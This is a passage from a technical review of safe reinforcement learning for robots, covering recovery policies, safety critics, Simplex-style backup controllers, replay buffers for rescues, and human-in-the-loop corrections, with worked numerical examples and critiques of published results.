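In most of the simulated tasks, the recovery policy was already active when most violations occurred. The share was over 95 percent in the simpler block task, more than 80 percent in the maze, and between 58 and 72 percent in the maze with camera images. In these cases the critic had detected the danger, but the recovery policy couldn't avert it, sometimes perhaps because the critic detected it too late. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that the software could call a person in such cases. On the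 surgical robot the share was zero, so the critic had missed the danger every time. Neither a better recovery policy nor a person on call would have prevented those violations, because both would act only after the critic detected danger.

### A buffer that stores only successful rescues

*Improving Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning using Unsupervised Action Planning* (Hsu, Huang and Ha, 2021) replaces the recovery policy with a memory of past rescues. The method needs a danger score between 0 (safe) and 1 (failure), which the designers calculate from a measurement such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. States scoring at least 0.5 count as dangerous. Whenever a single action takes the robot from a dangerous state to a safe one, the software stores that action in a "safety buffer", together with the reward and the main features of the state.

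After each episode, the software sorts the stored rescues into groups of similar states. The number of groups is roughly the square root of the number of rescues, so 400 rescues form about 20 groups. The next time the robot is in danger, the software finds the group that best matches the current state. If the policy's proposed action is in that group, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the robot carries out the action that earned the highest reward in that group.

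Hsu and colleagues tested the buffer on six simulated tasks, including pushing a tall block and turning an egg in a robot hand without crushing it. They added it to a standard on-policy learner that already had an adjustable penalty for danger. Failures during training fell by more than half in three tasks and by about a fifth in two, but stayed the same when the hand had to turn a pen. Lipton's intrinsic fear method had fewer failures than the buffer in two navigation tasks, but earned the lowest reward in one.

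Because the buffer holds no failed rescues, the software may repeat an action that saved the robot once but failed nine times in similar states. The buffer also stores only the last action of a rescue. A robot running towards the ledge may have to brake for several steps before it can turn back, but the buffer would store only the step in which it crossed into the safe zone. Hsu and colleagues describe the restriction to single actions as the method's main limitation and propose storing short sequences instead.

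### Failure-Aware RL

More recent work uses online learning to improve robots that can already do the task moderately well. *Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, January 2026) applies the recovery design to robot arms that start at this level. It counts an event as a failure only if a person has to fix it, for example when an object breaks or a ball rolls out of reach.

The designers collect three sets of data beforehand. Demonstrations of the task train the task policy, demonstrations of escapes from near-failures train the recovery policy, and recordings of failures help train a *world model*, a network that predicts the result of an action. For a real arm, each set took 10 to 20 minutes of remote control. In simulation, the designers produced failures by adding noise to the pretrained task policy, so that the recordings would resemble the failures expected during online learning.

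The world model serves as the safety critic. Before each action, it simulates the next few steps under the current task policy and adds up the predicted safety costs, giving later ones less weight. If the total exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy acts. Using the current task policy means the predictions can reflect changes in it. However, Li and colleagues keep the world model and the recovery policy fixed during online learning, so neither learns from new kinds of failure.

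They compared the method with Uni-O4, the same learner without protection, on four simulated tasks. Over a million steps of online learning, the method had 43.6 percent fewer failed episodes on average. They also replaced parts of the system one at a time. The table gives the average number of failed episodes.

| Simulated task | Full method | With Recovery RL's type of critic | With planning instead of a recovery policy |
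|---|---|---|---|
| Push a puck within a boundary | 951 | 1,251 | 1,112 |
| Kick a ball within a boundary | 879 | 1,687 | 2,023 |
| Push a fragile object around a wall | 3,393 | 4,234 | 3,753 |
| Push an object past a vase | 1,915 | 2,175 | 2,229 |

The world model helped most with the rolling ball, where the danger depends on how the ball continues to move. The difference in the vase task is small compared with the variation between runs. All the counts are far too high for a physical robot, because someone would have to clear up after each failure.

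Li and colleagues compared the method with Uni-O4 on a real Franka arm, using three tasks with 50 training episodes each. They report 73.1 percent fewer failures and an 11.3 percent improvement in performance. The 11.3 percent matches the robot's average gain over its own scores before online learning. By the same calculation, the unprotected Uni-O4 learner improved by 15 percent, although it started from lower scores. After training, the protected arm scored higher than the unprotected one in two tasks and slightly lower in the third, with large variation between trials. The experiment is therefore good evidence that protection reduces failures, but weak evidence that it helps the robot learn the task better.

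The task policy in this method trains on the executed recovery action, which ruined performance in Recovery RL's test. The different results may be due to how the two methods learn. The ledge robot kept a separate value for stepping forward, and nothing corrected it. Li and colleagues use an on-policy method that directly changes the probabilities of actions. If a retreat turns out better than expected, the update makes retreating more likely and the rejected action less likely. The update does the opposite if the retreat turns out worse than expected.

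Their theorem about the benefit of such "action correction" assumes that the second case does not occur. It requires safe actions to have a better expected outcome than risky ones, and the proof treats the recovery policy's actions as if they were average safe actions. But a recovery policy that only backs away may be safe and still do less for the task than most other safe actions would.

### SEVI

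A critic can also give confident but wrong estimates for situations its training data barely cover. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, October 2026) addresses this with a critic that estimates both the risk of an action and how well the data support that estimate. The recovery policy takes over if the risk is too high or the support is too weak.

The critic outputs four numbers for each state and action. One is the estimated risk, expressed as log-odds. The other three, written ν, α and β, describe the evidence behind it, and the software calculates

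uncertainty = β / (ν × (α − 1))

A larger ν means more evidence for the estimate. With α = 3 and β = 1, the uncertainty is 0.5 if ν is 1 and 0.1 if ν is 5. On the real robot, the uncertainty threshold was 0.45 and the risk threshold 0.65, so an uncertainty of 0.5 would trigger the recovery policy even if the estimated risk were low. Another way to estimate uncertainty is to train several critics and measure how much they disagree, but that took about 8 milliseconds per decision on the real robot, compared with 2.6 for the single critic.

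To check that the uncertainty reflects missing data, they trained critics on 20, 100 and 200 recorded failures from one spot where the robot tends to get stuck. The uncertainty there fell as the data increased.

They tested the method on two simulated tasks, pulling the middle block out of a stack and placing a nut on a peg. They also tested it on a real Franka arm, which had to plug in a USB connector without touching certain parts of a circuit board or pressing too hard. Each method trained on the real arm for three sessions of three hours each. The recovery policy learned beforehand from 200 rescues that people demonstrated by remote control, then stayed fixed. The table shows the average number of unsafe events per training run and the success rate of the final policy.

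| Method | Unsafe events: blocks | Unsafe events: nut | Unsafe events: USB | Final success: USB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERL, a standard system for learning on real robots | 270 | 450 | 56 | 71% |
| Soft actor-critic, a standard off-policy learner | 298 | 467 | 49 | 61% |
| Soft actor-critic with a penalty for violations | 281 | 410 | 37 | 70% |
| Ordinary safety critic (the SQRL type) with the same recovery policy | 220 | 358 | 35 | 68% |
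| SEVI, using only the risk threshold | 234 | 360 | 32 | 66% |
| SEVI, using both thresholds | 154 | 310 | 15 | 83% |

The new critic did about as well as the ordinary one when it used only the risk threshold, so most of the gain came from the uncertainty threshold. Part of the gain could come from greater caution. Shithil and Liu report that moving both thresholds by 20 percent changed the success rate by less than nine percent, but they don't report how the number of unsafe events changed. An ordinary critic with a lower risk threshold might therefore also have avoided some unsafe events.

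The critic's accuracy dropped when the surroundings changed. With unfamiliar objects and cables around the USB socket, it recognised 57 percent of unsafe attempts, only slightly more than the ordinary critic's 51 percent. Its advantage was mostly in raising fewer false alarms, on 9 percent of safe attempts compared with the ordinary critic's 35 percent.

If the critic doesn't learn online, SEVI's uncertainty threshold permanently rules out actions that the recorded data don't cover, including some better ways of doing the task.

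Like Failure-Aware RL, SEVI stores the executed action for the task policy. Its learner is off-policy, so the loop from the ledge example could occur in principle. Shithil and Liu name repeated switching between the two policies as a weakness early in training. The switching became less frequent in the one training session they show in full. The task learner also trains on 50 successful demonstrations, which probably helps it find actions that the critic accepts.

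### Whether the task policy depends on its rescuer

A task policy that never experiences the consequences of its worst proposals may not learn to avoid them. In the ledge example, stepping forward ends up with a value of 4.95 and turning aside with 5. The robot prefers to turn aside only because retreating wastes time. Thananjeyan and colleagues train the task policy with soft actor-critic, which deliberately keeps some randomness in its choices. With their settings and only these two actions, it would choose each with a probability roughly proportional to e^(value/0.2), so it would still propose stepping off the ledge about 44 percent of the time.

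The task reward can make this worse because, by itself, it doesn't encourage careful behavior. In the block tasks, the robot received −1 for every step until it had lifted the block, and toppling a block ended the episode with no further reward. An attempt that topples a block at step 10 therefore scores −10, while a careful attempt that hasn't succeeded after 40 steps scores −40.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) describes tests of *shields*, filters that use a model to block unsafe actions, in six simulated grid worlds. A learner that suddenly lost its shield partway through training had fewer violations than one that never had a shield, although the paper describes it as overly reliant on the shield. Averaged over the six worlds, the learner that lost its shield had 1,867 violations in 5,000 training episodes and 502 afterwards, compared with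 3,153 and 1,023 for the learner that never had one.

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports the opposite result for a computer game in which two snakes compete. After 270,000 training episodes, the researchers ran all the learners without a shield, and the one that had trained without it performed best. It also avoided violations better than learners that had lost 100 points for every blocked action. The researchers suspect that those learners struggled to connect the penalty with the danger because the shield blocked actions well before anything bad happened.

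The two results may differ because of how well the unprotected learner did in each case. In the grid worlds it rarely reached its goal, so it learned little that was useful. In the snake game it trained for a very long time, and its collisions did no damage. A physical robot is closer to the grid worlds in this respect, because it can't withstand that many failures.

Designers can avoid the problem by keeping the recovery policy on permanently. What the task policy has learned still matters, because the critic sometimes fails to flag a dangerous action. If the ledge robot's task policy proposes stepping off in 44 percent of its visits to the edge, and the critic fails to flag 1 in 100 of those proposals, the robot falls about once in 230 visits.

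A penalty for each rescue reduces this risk. If the software subtracts 2 from the reward whenever the recovery policy takes over, the value of stepping forward settles at 2.95. By the same formula, the robot then proposes that step only about once in 28,000 visits. The improved training that Krasowski and colleagues observed supports using a penalty, but the snake game shows that it doesn't always work. A penalty also makes false alarms worse, because the task policy learns to avoid harmless actions that the critic wrongly rejects.

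A fall in the number of takeovers during training would suggest that the task policy is becoming safe by itself. Shithil and Liu's one complete training curve shows this fall. But neither they nor Li and colleagues state whether the recovery policy was on when they evaluated the final task policy. Running the task policy alone in a simulator would show how much it had learned about danger.

If the task policy eventually has to work alone, designers can withdraw the protection gradually. In the grid worlds, the researchers slowly lowered the probability of applying the shield from 1 to 0, so the learner experienced the consequences of a few bad choices while the shield still blocked most of them. The learner had 27 violations during training and 5 afterwards, compared with 1,867 and 502 when they removed the shield suddenly. Some of the reduction during training came from the shield itself,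 which remained partly active. For the ledge robot, 27 falls might be acceptable from a low step onto foam, but not from the real ledge.

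## Backup controllers that take over, and the buffer that holds their actions

When a robot works near a real ledge, even a few falls are too many, so designers can leave the protection on permanently and use a backup controller that does not learn. Engineers can analyse the controller's physical model or fixed rules before the robot moves, whereas a learned recovery policy is only as good as its training data. Each rescue also produces a record of how to get back from a dangerous state, and several recent systems store these records in a separate buffer.

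### The Simplex idea

The principle comes from control engineering, where a *Simplex architecture* pairs a simple, verified controller with a complex one that performs well but cannot be fully verified. A monitor gives control to the simple controller when the machine approaches an unsafe state. *S3A* (2012) describes this as "using simplicity to control complexity" and lists remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and avionics among the early uses. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used Simplex to test new controllers safely and to update controllers on a running system. A robot that changes its policy 20 times a second is an extreme case of updating a running system.

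The backup can be very simple. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which stops aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup controller performs one predefined manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull upwards. The primary controller can be a neural network or a human pilot.

Engineers certify only the backup controller and the module that decides when to switch to it, as *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) explains. So the learned policy can keep changing without a new certificate. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still builds on Simplex for this reason, and its stated aim is to limit what the learned controller may do rather than verify the controller.

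Verifying the backup can also be difficult. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that checks during operation can replace an advance proof that the backup is safe. In one of its case studies, neural networks that occasionally issued unsafe commands still prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft.

In a basic Simplex system, the complex controller learns nothing from a takeover. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes a variant, Neural Simplex, that passes some information from the safe controller to the complex one to avoid unnecessary takeovers. Later systems train the learner on the backup controller's actions.

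### Where the learner may act

Mao, Cai and Sha (2025) built such a system in *Real-DRL* for robots that learn during operation. Sha had described the Simplex idea in a 2001 article.

The designers first define a *safe set* by limiting measured quantities, such as speed and body height, to ranges centred on target values. For example, suppose a robot walks along a ridge with a drop on both sides. Let x be its distance from the middle of the path, and let the safe set end at x = 1 metre. The learner may act only in a smaller region, which the designers get by multiplying every limit by a factor η. With η = 0.6, this region ends at x = 0.6 metres.

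The strip between 0.6 and 1 metre is the *buffer zone*, a region of states unrelated to replay buffers. The backup controller takes over when the robot leaves the learner's region and hands control back when the robot returns to it. The zone is necessary because sensors, software and motors all take time to respond.

Mao and colleagues measured one of these delays, the time the software needs to calculate a rescue. It took 14 milliseconds on a desktop computer, 36 on a computer made for robots and 150 on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. A robot that drifts sideways at half a metre a second moves 7.5 centimetres in 150 milliseconds, and the zone is easily wide enough to allow for that. Speed limits are harder to enforce, because a kick can change a robot's speed almost instantly. The real robot in their tests had to stay within 0.6 metres a second of its target speed. If it was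 already 0.3 above the target, a kick that added 0.4 would push it out of the safe set before the controller could act.

### The controller and its assumption

At the moment of takeover, the controller updates a simple model of the robot's motion from the latest sensor readings:

next error = A × error + B × command + mismatch

The backup controller's command is a matrix times the error, which is the difference between the robot's state and a target state inside the learner's region. The target is a fixed fraction χ of the state at takeover, so with χ = 0.3, a robot that is at 0.6 metres when the backup takes over heads for 0.18 metres. A solver chooses the matrix so that the robot remains in the safe set, stays within its motor limits and returns to the learner's region.

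A and B in the controller's model come from physics, and updating them can affect the robot's safety. In a simulation with randomly placed stones, a controller with a fixed model could not keep a four-legged robot safe, while one with an updated model could, even when the robot received sudden kicks.

The mismatch is everything the model leaves out, such as ice or an unexpected load. The safety proof assumes that a weighted square of the mismatch never exceeds a bound κ. Mao and colleagues set κ to 0.01 for the real robot but report no measurement that supports this value. In case the assumption fails, the software estimates the current mismatch from the previous step and adds a correcting command if the estimate exceeds κ. This should work well against a steady error, such as a heavy load, but the correction comes one step late for a sudden error.

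The proof also applies only within a patch of states around the target. If θ is the half-width of the patch as a fraction of the safety limits, the rescue starts inside the patch only if

(1 − χ) × η < θ

On the ridge, with θ = 0.5, the patch extends from 0.32 metres on one side of the middle to 0.68 metres on the other, so it includes the starting point at 0.6. The published settings for the real robot are η = 0.6, χ = 0.3 and θ = 0.3. With these, the patch would end at 0.48 metres and the rescue would start outside it. The settings for the simulated four-legged robot fail the same condition. Elsewhere, the paper gives η = 0.3 for the real robot, which meets this condition but violates another that limits the mismatch. Unless these values are misprints, the theorem does not cover either four-legged robot, and the evidence for their safety is experimental.

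### Two buffers and a sampling rule

The learner's own steps go to one replay buffer, and the backup controller's steps go to another. Both buffers store the executed action, the reward and the next state. A single task policy and its critic train on both buffers and continue training while the backup controller is acting. The backup controller itself is fixed, unlike in Recovery RL, where the dangerous experience also trains the policy that takes over.

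The share of rescues in each minibatch depends on how close the robot currently is to its limits. The software calculates an indicator V(s), which is 0 at the target and 1 on the edge of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the safe set. On the ridge, V is simply x², with x in metres. For a minibatch of L transitions,

number of rescue samples = min(L, ⌈L × (ρ₁ × V(s) + ρ₂)⌉)

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, and the designers choose ρ₁ and ρ₂. Suppose L = 256, ρ₁ = 1, ρ₂ = 0 and V = 0.3, which corresponds to x = 0.55 metres. Then 256 × 0.3 = 76.8, so the minibatch contains 77 rescue samples and 179 of the learner's own steps.

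The published settings make the rule behave very differently in different experiments:

| V | Example above (L = 256) | Simulated four-legged robot (L = 512) | Cart-pole (L = 512) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 26 | 52 |
| 0.05 | 13 | 26 | 308 |
| 0.3 | 77 | 28 | 512 |
| 1 | 256 | 31 | 512 |

For the simulated four-legged robot (ρ₁ = 0.01, ρ₂ = 0.05), the share of rescues is nearly constant at 5 to 6 percent, so we can learn little about state-dependent sampling from its results. For the cart-pole (ρ₁ = 10, ρ₂ = 0.1), the learner trains only on rescues once V reaches 0.09. With the same settings on the ridge, this would happen 30 centimetres from the middle, well inside the learner's region.

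Mao and colleagues argue that the rule makes the learner concentrate on safety when safety is at stake. But the rescue samples can come from anywhere in the buffer zone, so a robot near the right-hand drop may train on rescues from the left-hand one. A single update also hardly changes the robot's next command. The rule's more important effect is probably on the average share of rescue samples over a whole run. This share falls as the robot learns to stay near its target. A share that shrinks on a fixed schedule might work just as well, but the experiments do not test this.

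Dividing the data by whether the learner or the backup controller acted should keep an action's good and bad outcomes together, which avoids the bias from sampling by outcome. But the published algorithm stores the learner's step only if the robot is still in the learner's region afterwards, so the step that causes a takeover goes into neither buffer. If an action carries the robot across the border one time in five, the learner's buffer contains only the four harmless attempts out of every five. The paper's main text describes the storage more loosely, in a way that would include the missing step. Anyone who copies the method should store this step, since it is the clearest record of the learner's mistake.

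### How well Real-DRL worked

The physical robot was a Unitree A1 that had learned to walk in a simulator at 0.6 metres a second and then had to walk indoors at 0.35. Mao and colleagues compared Real-DRL with Phy-DRL, which adds a learned command to one from a physical model. Real-DRL kept the real robot within its safety limits, but Phy-DRL did not, either with its simulator policy unchanged or with further training on the robot. Real-DRL also kept the robot safe through combinations of disturbances that were new to the learner, including a load of about 1.8 kilograms dropped on its back, kicks, a side push and faults in the computer's timing. The evidence is plots and videos, without counts of failures over many trials.

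They switched the controller off in the 1st and 20th episodes to test how much the policy had learned. By the 20th, after 300 seconds of operation, the robot could walk safely without the controller.

In the simulator, a Unitree Go2 had to pass four waypoints on uneven ground with trees, rocks and patches of ice. They tested the policies after 4,500 training episodes and report one outcome for each method:

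| Method | Waypoints reached | Outcome | Time | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner with a safety-based reward only | 0 | Fell | – | – |
| Phy-DRL | 1 | Collided | – | – |
| Runtime assurance with a fixed model | 2 | Fell | – | – |
| Neural Simplex | 2 | Collided | – | – |
| Real-DRL's backup controller alone | 4 | Finished | 55.5 s | 26,818 J |
| Real-DRL | 4 | Finished | 45.3 s | 21,742 J |

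The backup controller completed the course without any learning, so it probably accounts for most of the safety. Learning cut travel time by 18 percent and energy use by 19 percent.

The cart-pole experiments, also simulated, were meant to separate the effects of the parts. In one, the learner kept its backup controller but did not train on the rescues. It learned more slowly and less steadily, and it earned less reward. This is good evidence that the rescues are useful training data, at least for this task.

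Another experiment is weaker evidence for separate buffers. The learner spent 90 percent of its time in familiar conditions and 10 percent in an unusual environment, then had to work in the unusual one without its backup controller. The version with two buffers and the sampling rule was clearly safer than the one with a single buffer and random sampling. But the two versions differed in both storage and sampling, and with ρ₁ = 10, the first probably trained on rescues far more often. The gain probably came from the sampling, because a single labelled buffer with the same deletion and sampling rules should work just as well.

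The backup controller was needed less as training went on. In the 5th episode, with the controller switched off, the policy kept the cart and pole within their limits from five random starting states. After the 50th episode, or about 17 minutes of operation, the controller rarely had to act.

### CogRun

*Cognitively-Grounded On-Device Runtime Learning for Ground Robots in Unknown Physical Environments* (Cai, Mao and Lebiere, August 2026) adapts Cai and Mao's earlier design to a robot that has to cross a forest. The method, CogRun, again has one buffer for the learner and one for the backup controller, but it has no smaller region inside the safe set, so the controller takes over at the edge of the safe set itself. The safe set already includes a margin, because it requires the robot to stay at least 1.2 metres from obstacles.

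The main change is in how the software chooses what to replay. It gives every stored transition a score,

score = similarity + frequency and recency

and takes the highest-scoring transitions from each buffer. Similarity is 1 / (1 + distance), where the distance is between the stored transition and the current one. It is 1 for an exact match and approaches 0 for very different situations. For the other part, the software sorts transitions into groups and calculates

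log(sum of (time since each member of the group)^(−λ))

so large groups and recent ones score higher. The idea comes from psychological models of human memory.

This score may give too little weight to rare dangers. Suppose λ = 0.5. A group with members from 1, 4 and 16 steps ago scores log(1 + 0.5 + 0.25) = 0.56. A rescue from 100 steps ago that is alone in its group scores log(0.1) = −2.3. An exact match to the current situation adds only 1 for similarity, which raises the score to −1.3. The software would therefore replay common rescues instead of the one that fits. Cai and colleagues do not report their value of λ, so the effect may be smaller in practice. They name better measures of all three quantities as future work.

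The rescue buffer also influences the robot's actions directly. The software averages the actions of the retrieved rescues, giving more weight to higher scores, and mixes the result with the policy's own command. The share of the remembered action is V, up to a maximum of 1. At V = 0.3, the robot's command is 70 percent policy and 30 percent memory, and the memory's share grows towards the edge of the safe set. Much like Hsu's memory of successful rescues, the buffer helps protect the robot, which a replay buffer normally doesn't do. Averaging can be unsafe, however, because if one stored rescue went round a tree to the left and another to the right, their average goes straight at the tree.

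In the forest experiment, a four-legged robot learned to turn camera images into motion commands over 20 consecutive trips, with all computing on board. With CogRun, it never fell or collided, and it completed 19 trips. On the other trip, it reached a "dead zone", an area too difficult for it to cross safely. With Real-DRL, it fell 7 times, collided twice and completed 10 trips. Two older methods with backup controllers had 9 and 10 falls and collisions, respectively.

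Twenty trips are too few to establish that CogRun is safe, since no failures in 20 independent trips is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 14 percent. The difference from Real-DRL would be unlikely to be chance if the trips were independent, but each method learned continuously over its 20 trips, so one bad stretch of learning could have caused several falls. Cai and colleagues also do not state whether all four methods used the same backup controller. CogRun's included a route planner for unknown terrain, which could explain part of the difference if the other methods lacked one.

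The seven falls matter for Real-DRL too, because its safety guarantee depends on the robot's model and limits being adequate, and in this forest at least one of these evidently was not.

CogRun's parts were tested on a simulated off-road vehicle. Over five runs of 60 episodes, score-based replay earned more reward than random replay, and adding the remembered actions earned more still. None of the three variants merged the two buffers, so the experiment does not test whether keeping them separate helps.

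### A teacher without a guarantee

A learned policy can serve as a backup in place of a verified controller. In *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) used one such policy, the teacher, to protect a student that was learning to change lanes on a simulated highway. The teacher had trained on a simpler highway, where it was rewarded only for distance travelled. On the new highway it drove slowly and cautiously, but it crashed in only about 1 percent of episodes.

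The trigger is a cost that measures how closely the car follows or precedes another:

cost = max(0, 1 − gap / (1.2 seconds × speed))

At 20 metres a second, a gap of 18 metres gives a cost of 0.25. Once the cost exceeds a threshold, the teacher drives for the rest of the episode, so takeovers last much longer than in Real-DRL. Every 4,000 steps, the software adjusts the threshold by adding half the difference between a reference takeover rate (5 percent worked best) and the recent rate. If the teacher has been driving 25 percent of the time, the threshold falls by 0.1, so the teacher takes over sooner. This tends to raise the takeover rate further, and the rate falls again only if the student drives better.

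Student and teacher transitions go to separate buffers, and the student's step that triggers the takeover stays in the student's buffer. Each minibatch follows the rule

teacher samples = η × minibatch size, student samples = (1 − η) × minibatch size

where η is now a mixing share that depends on the recent takeover rate. Huang and colleagues do not give the exact function. If η equals that rate, a rate of 5 percent puts about 13 teacher samples in a minibatch of 256. The minibatch would then have roughly the same proportions as recent driving, so the second buffer would add little emphasis on danger. They present this as an advantage, because the student's ordinary driving dominates its later training.

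They also multiply the influence of each teacher sample by

probability that the student would take the action / probability that the teacher would take it

within fixed limits. If the teacher brakes with a probability of 0.8 and the student would do so with a probability of 0.2, the sample gets a weight of 0.25. The student therefore learns least from the rescue actions it is least likely to choose, although those may be the ones it most needs. In the tests the weighting nevertheless helped. Without it, the crash rate in medium traffic rose from 1 to 5 percent.

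With the complete method, the student crashed in 1 to 2 percent of test episodes, depending on traffic, compared with 5 to 6 percent for a standard constrained learner without a teacher. In medium traffic, the student was as safe as its teacher and drove faster, at 21.8 metres a second instead of 18.8. On recorded traffic from a real highway, its crash rate was 9 percent, compared with 10 percent for a retrained copy of the teacher. All the tested variants kept both buffers.

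A theorem in Huang and colleagues' paper limits how far the reward of the student and teacher together can differ from the teacher's own. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99 and five possible actions, this limit is tighter than the trivial one only if takeovers cover more than 99.4 percent of the disagreement between the two policies. Huang and colleagues note that the theorem guarantees neither improvement nor safety.

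### What rescues leave out

When a backup controller rescues the robot, the learner gets one example of how to recover from a dangerous state, but no data on what its own next action would have done, because the controller prevented that action. The same is true when a person takes over.

This gap can affect behaviour even where the learner is in control. Suppose the ridge robot is 0.55 metres from the middle, and continuing along the path from there is worth 5. A step outwards takes it to 0.65 metres, and the controller then steps back in. Neither step earns a reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, the position at 0.65 metres is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the outward step is worth 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05. This is less than 5, so the robot should stay on the path.

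At 0.65 metres, however, the rescue buffer contains only steps back in, so the critic's value for a further step outwards is extrapolated from other states. Suppose that value is 6. The robots of Mao's and Cai's groups use deep deterministic policy gradient, an off-policy method that assumes the learner's own preferred action will come next. It would value the step out to 0.65 metres at 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 and choose it over staying on the path. Designers could avoid this error by using the controller's action in the calculation whenever the next state lies in the buffer zone, since the controller is certain to act there.

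The choice of reward can also help. In the cart-pole tests, and as part of the reward for the four-legged robots, Real-DRL rewards any reduction in a weighted squared distance from the target state. The learner therefore loses reward when it steps outwards within its own region, and its network can extend this pattern beyond the border. But the controller earns most of the lost reward back when it returns the robot towards the target. If a step outwards loses 0.2 and the controller's step back earns 0.2, the net loss with a discount factor of 0.9 is only 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.02. CogRun subtracts a further 0.5 for each step under the controller, which gives the learner a clear incentive to avoid takeovers.

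A good controller also limits the range of states in the data. If it always turns the ridge robot round before it passes 0.7 metres, neither buffer ever contains a state at 0.9 metres. The learner then has no examples of recovering from there, which it will need to do if the controller fails. The tests with Real-DRL's controller switched off do not establish whether the policy could recover from beyond the border. In the cart-pole tests, the policy started within its limits and stayed there, which shows only that it had learned to avoid the border, although that is the more useful skill.

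Finally, the records contain only the actions the backup controller takes to avoid danger. A controller built for safety may brake hard when a slight turn would have been enough, and a learner that never acts in the buffer zone cannot discover that the turn would work.

Designers can fill some of these gaps with simulated failures. They could also use the backup controller's own model to predict, at each takeover, where the learner's command would have led, and store the prediction labeled as a guess. None of the three systems does this. The predictions would be most reliable for the first step or two, because a linear model of small errors around a target doesn't apply to a robot that is already falling.

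## Human takeovers and the storage of corrections

A person can rescue a robot from situations that no backup controller was designed for, such as when its gripper holds a memory card at a slight angle. In human-in-the-loop training, the person watches the robot learn, takes control when it seems about to fail, and hands control back once it is back on course. Most current work starts from HIL-SERL, the system Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) presented in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*.

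### How HIL-SERL stores a correction

Training on a new task goes as follows:

1. A person steers the arm by remote control and records about 200 moments of success and 1,000 of non-success. A classifier learns to tell them apart, and its output becomes the robot's reward.
2. The person demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times. The software stores these steps in a demonstration buffer.
3. The robot attempts the task with its current policy. The person can take control at any step with a 3D mouse, and the robot then carries out the person's command instead of the policy's.
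4. The software stores the person's steps in both the demonstration buffer and an online buffer. It stores the policy's own steps, including those just before and after the takeover, only in the online buffer.
5. Each minibatch takes half its transitions from each buffer. The critic and the policy train on it, and the robot regularly receives the updated policy.

Suppose a person with a joystick, rather than a backup controller, takes over at step 91 of the ledge walk. Steps 1 to 90 go only to the online buffer, and steps 91 to 100 go to both buffers. Later papers sometimes shorten this description. The AutoSERL paper, for example, mentions only that corrected trajectories enter "the replay buffer".

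Because corrections are stored in both buffers, the learner trains on them much more often than on the mistakes that led to them. Suppose the demonstration buffer holds 2,000 demonstrated steps and 500 corrected ones, and the online buffer holds 20,000 steps, including the same 500 corrections. In a minibatch of 256, drawn half from each buffer, each corrected step appears 128/2,500 + 128/20,000 = 0.058 times on average, while the mistake just before it appears only 0.006 times. The learner therefore trains on the corrected step nine times as often as on the mistake. If the online buffer grows to 100,000 steps with no new corrections, the ratio rises to 41.

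This imbalance doesn't distort the estimated risk as a buffer for violations would, because a person's successful and unsuccessful actions are stored in the same buffers. But HIL-SERL puts no label or penalty on the mistake, so the critic can assign it a low value only by learning that the state it led to has a low value.

### What HIL-SERL achieved

The tasks included assembling parts of a computer, a shelf and a car dashboard, and some tasks used two arms. In the table, "imitation" is HG-DAgger, which copies demonstrations and corrections without using a reward. It had as many training episodes as HIL-SERL and about as many corrections, except in the last two rows, where it copied only demonstrations.

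| Task | HIL-SERL training time | Success: imitation | Success: HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 h | 29% | 100% |
| Pick up and insert a USB plug | 2.5 h | 26% | 100% |
| Assemble a car dashboard | 2 h | 41% | 100% |
| Hand an object from arm to arm | 2.5 h | 79% | 100% |
| Fit a timing belt | 6 h | 2% | 100% |
| Flip an object in a pan | 1 h | 46% | 100% |
| Whip a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 h | 8% | 100% |

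Each score comes from 100 attempts, so the true failure rate could still be around 3 percent. The Jenga robot received no live corrections because a whip strike is too fast for a person to intervene usefully.

Corrections mattered most on tasks that require continuous adjustment. When Luo and colleagues gave the learner 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it succeeded in 48 percent of attempts on the memory card task, none on the dashboard task, and 100 percent on the pan task. Corrections come from states the robot reaches through its own mistakes, and a person who demonstrates the task well rarely visits those states.

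The intervention rate, the share of steps under human control, fell to zero by the end of training, and the takeovers became shorter. This is good evidence of progress because the robot later succeeded alone. The rate by itself is a weak measure of safety, though, because a less cautious or more tired supervisor also intervenes less.

HIL-SERL also warns against repeated long takeovers that finish the task for the robot. Early in training, these lead the critic to overestimate values, which makes learning unstable. Short, specific corrections worked better.

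### Late and inconsistent takeovers

People don't always intervene at the same moment, even in identical situations. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this in *GAINS*. Two operators watched 100 videos of failing robots five times each and marked when they would take over. For both operators, more than half of the takeover times differed by over a third of a second, and for one of them, 13 percent differed by more than 3.3 seconds. The ledge walk lasts five seconds, so a person who took over 3.3 seconds after step 91 would be too late to prevent the fall at step 100.

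Bad timing also affects learning if the software treats a takeover as evidence of a mistake. GAINS gives a reward of 10 for success and −1 for the step just before a takeover. If the person reacts late, the penalty falls on a step after the mistake, which may have been a sensible attempt to recover. Similar states then don't always receive the same penalty.

An ordinary critic averages these outcomes into one number. The GAINS critic estimates the whole range of possible total rewards, and the robot uses the lower part of that range to choose among several actions the policy proposes. Suppose one action has ten equally likely outcomes, three of −1 and seven of 8, while another action always gives 5. The first has the higher average, 5.3, but its seven lowest outcomes average 4.1, so a robot that compares the lowest 70 percent chooses the second.

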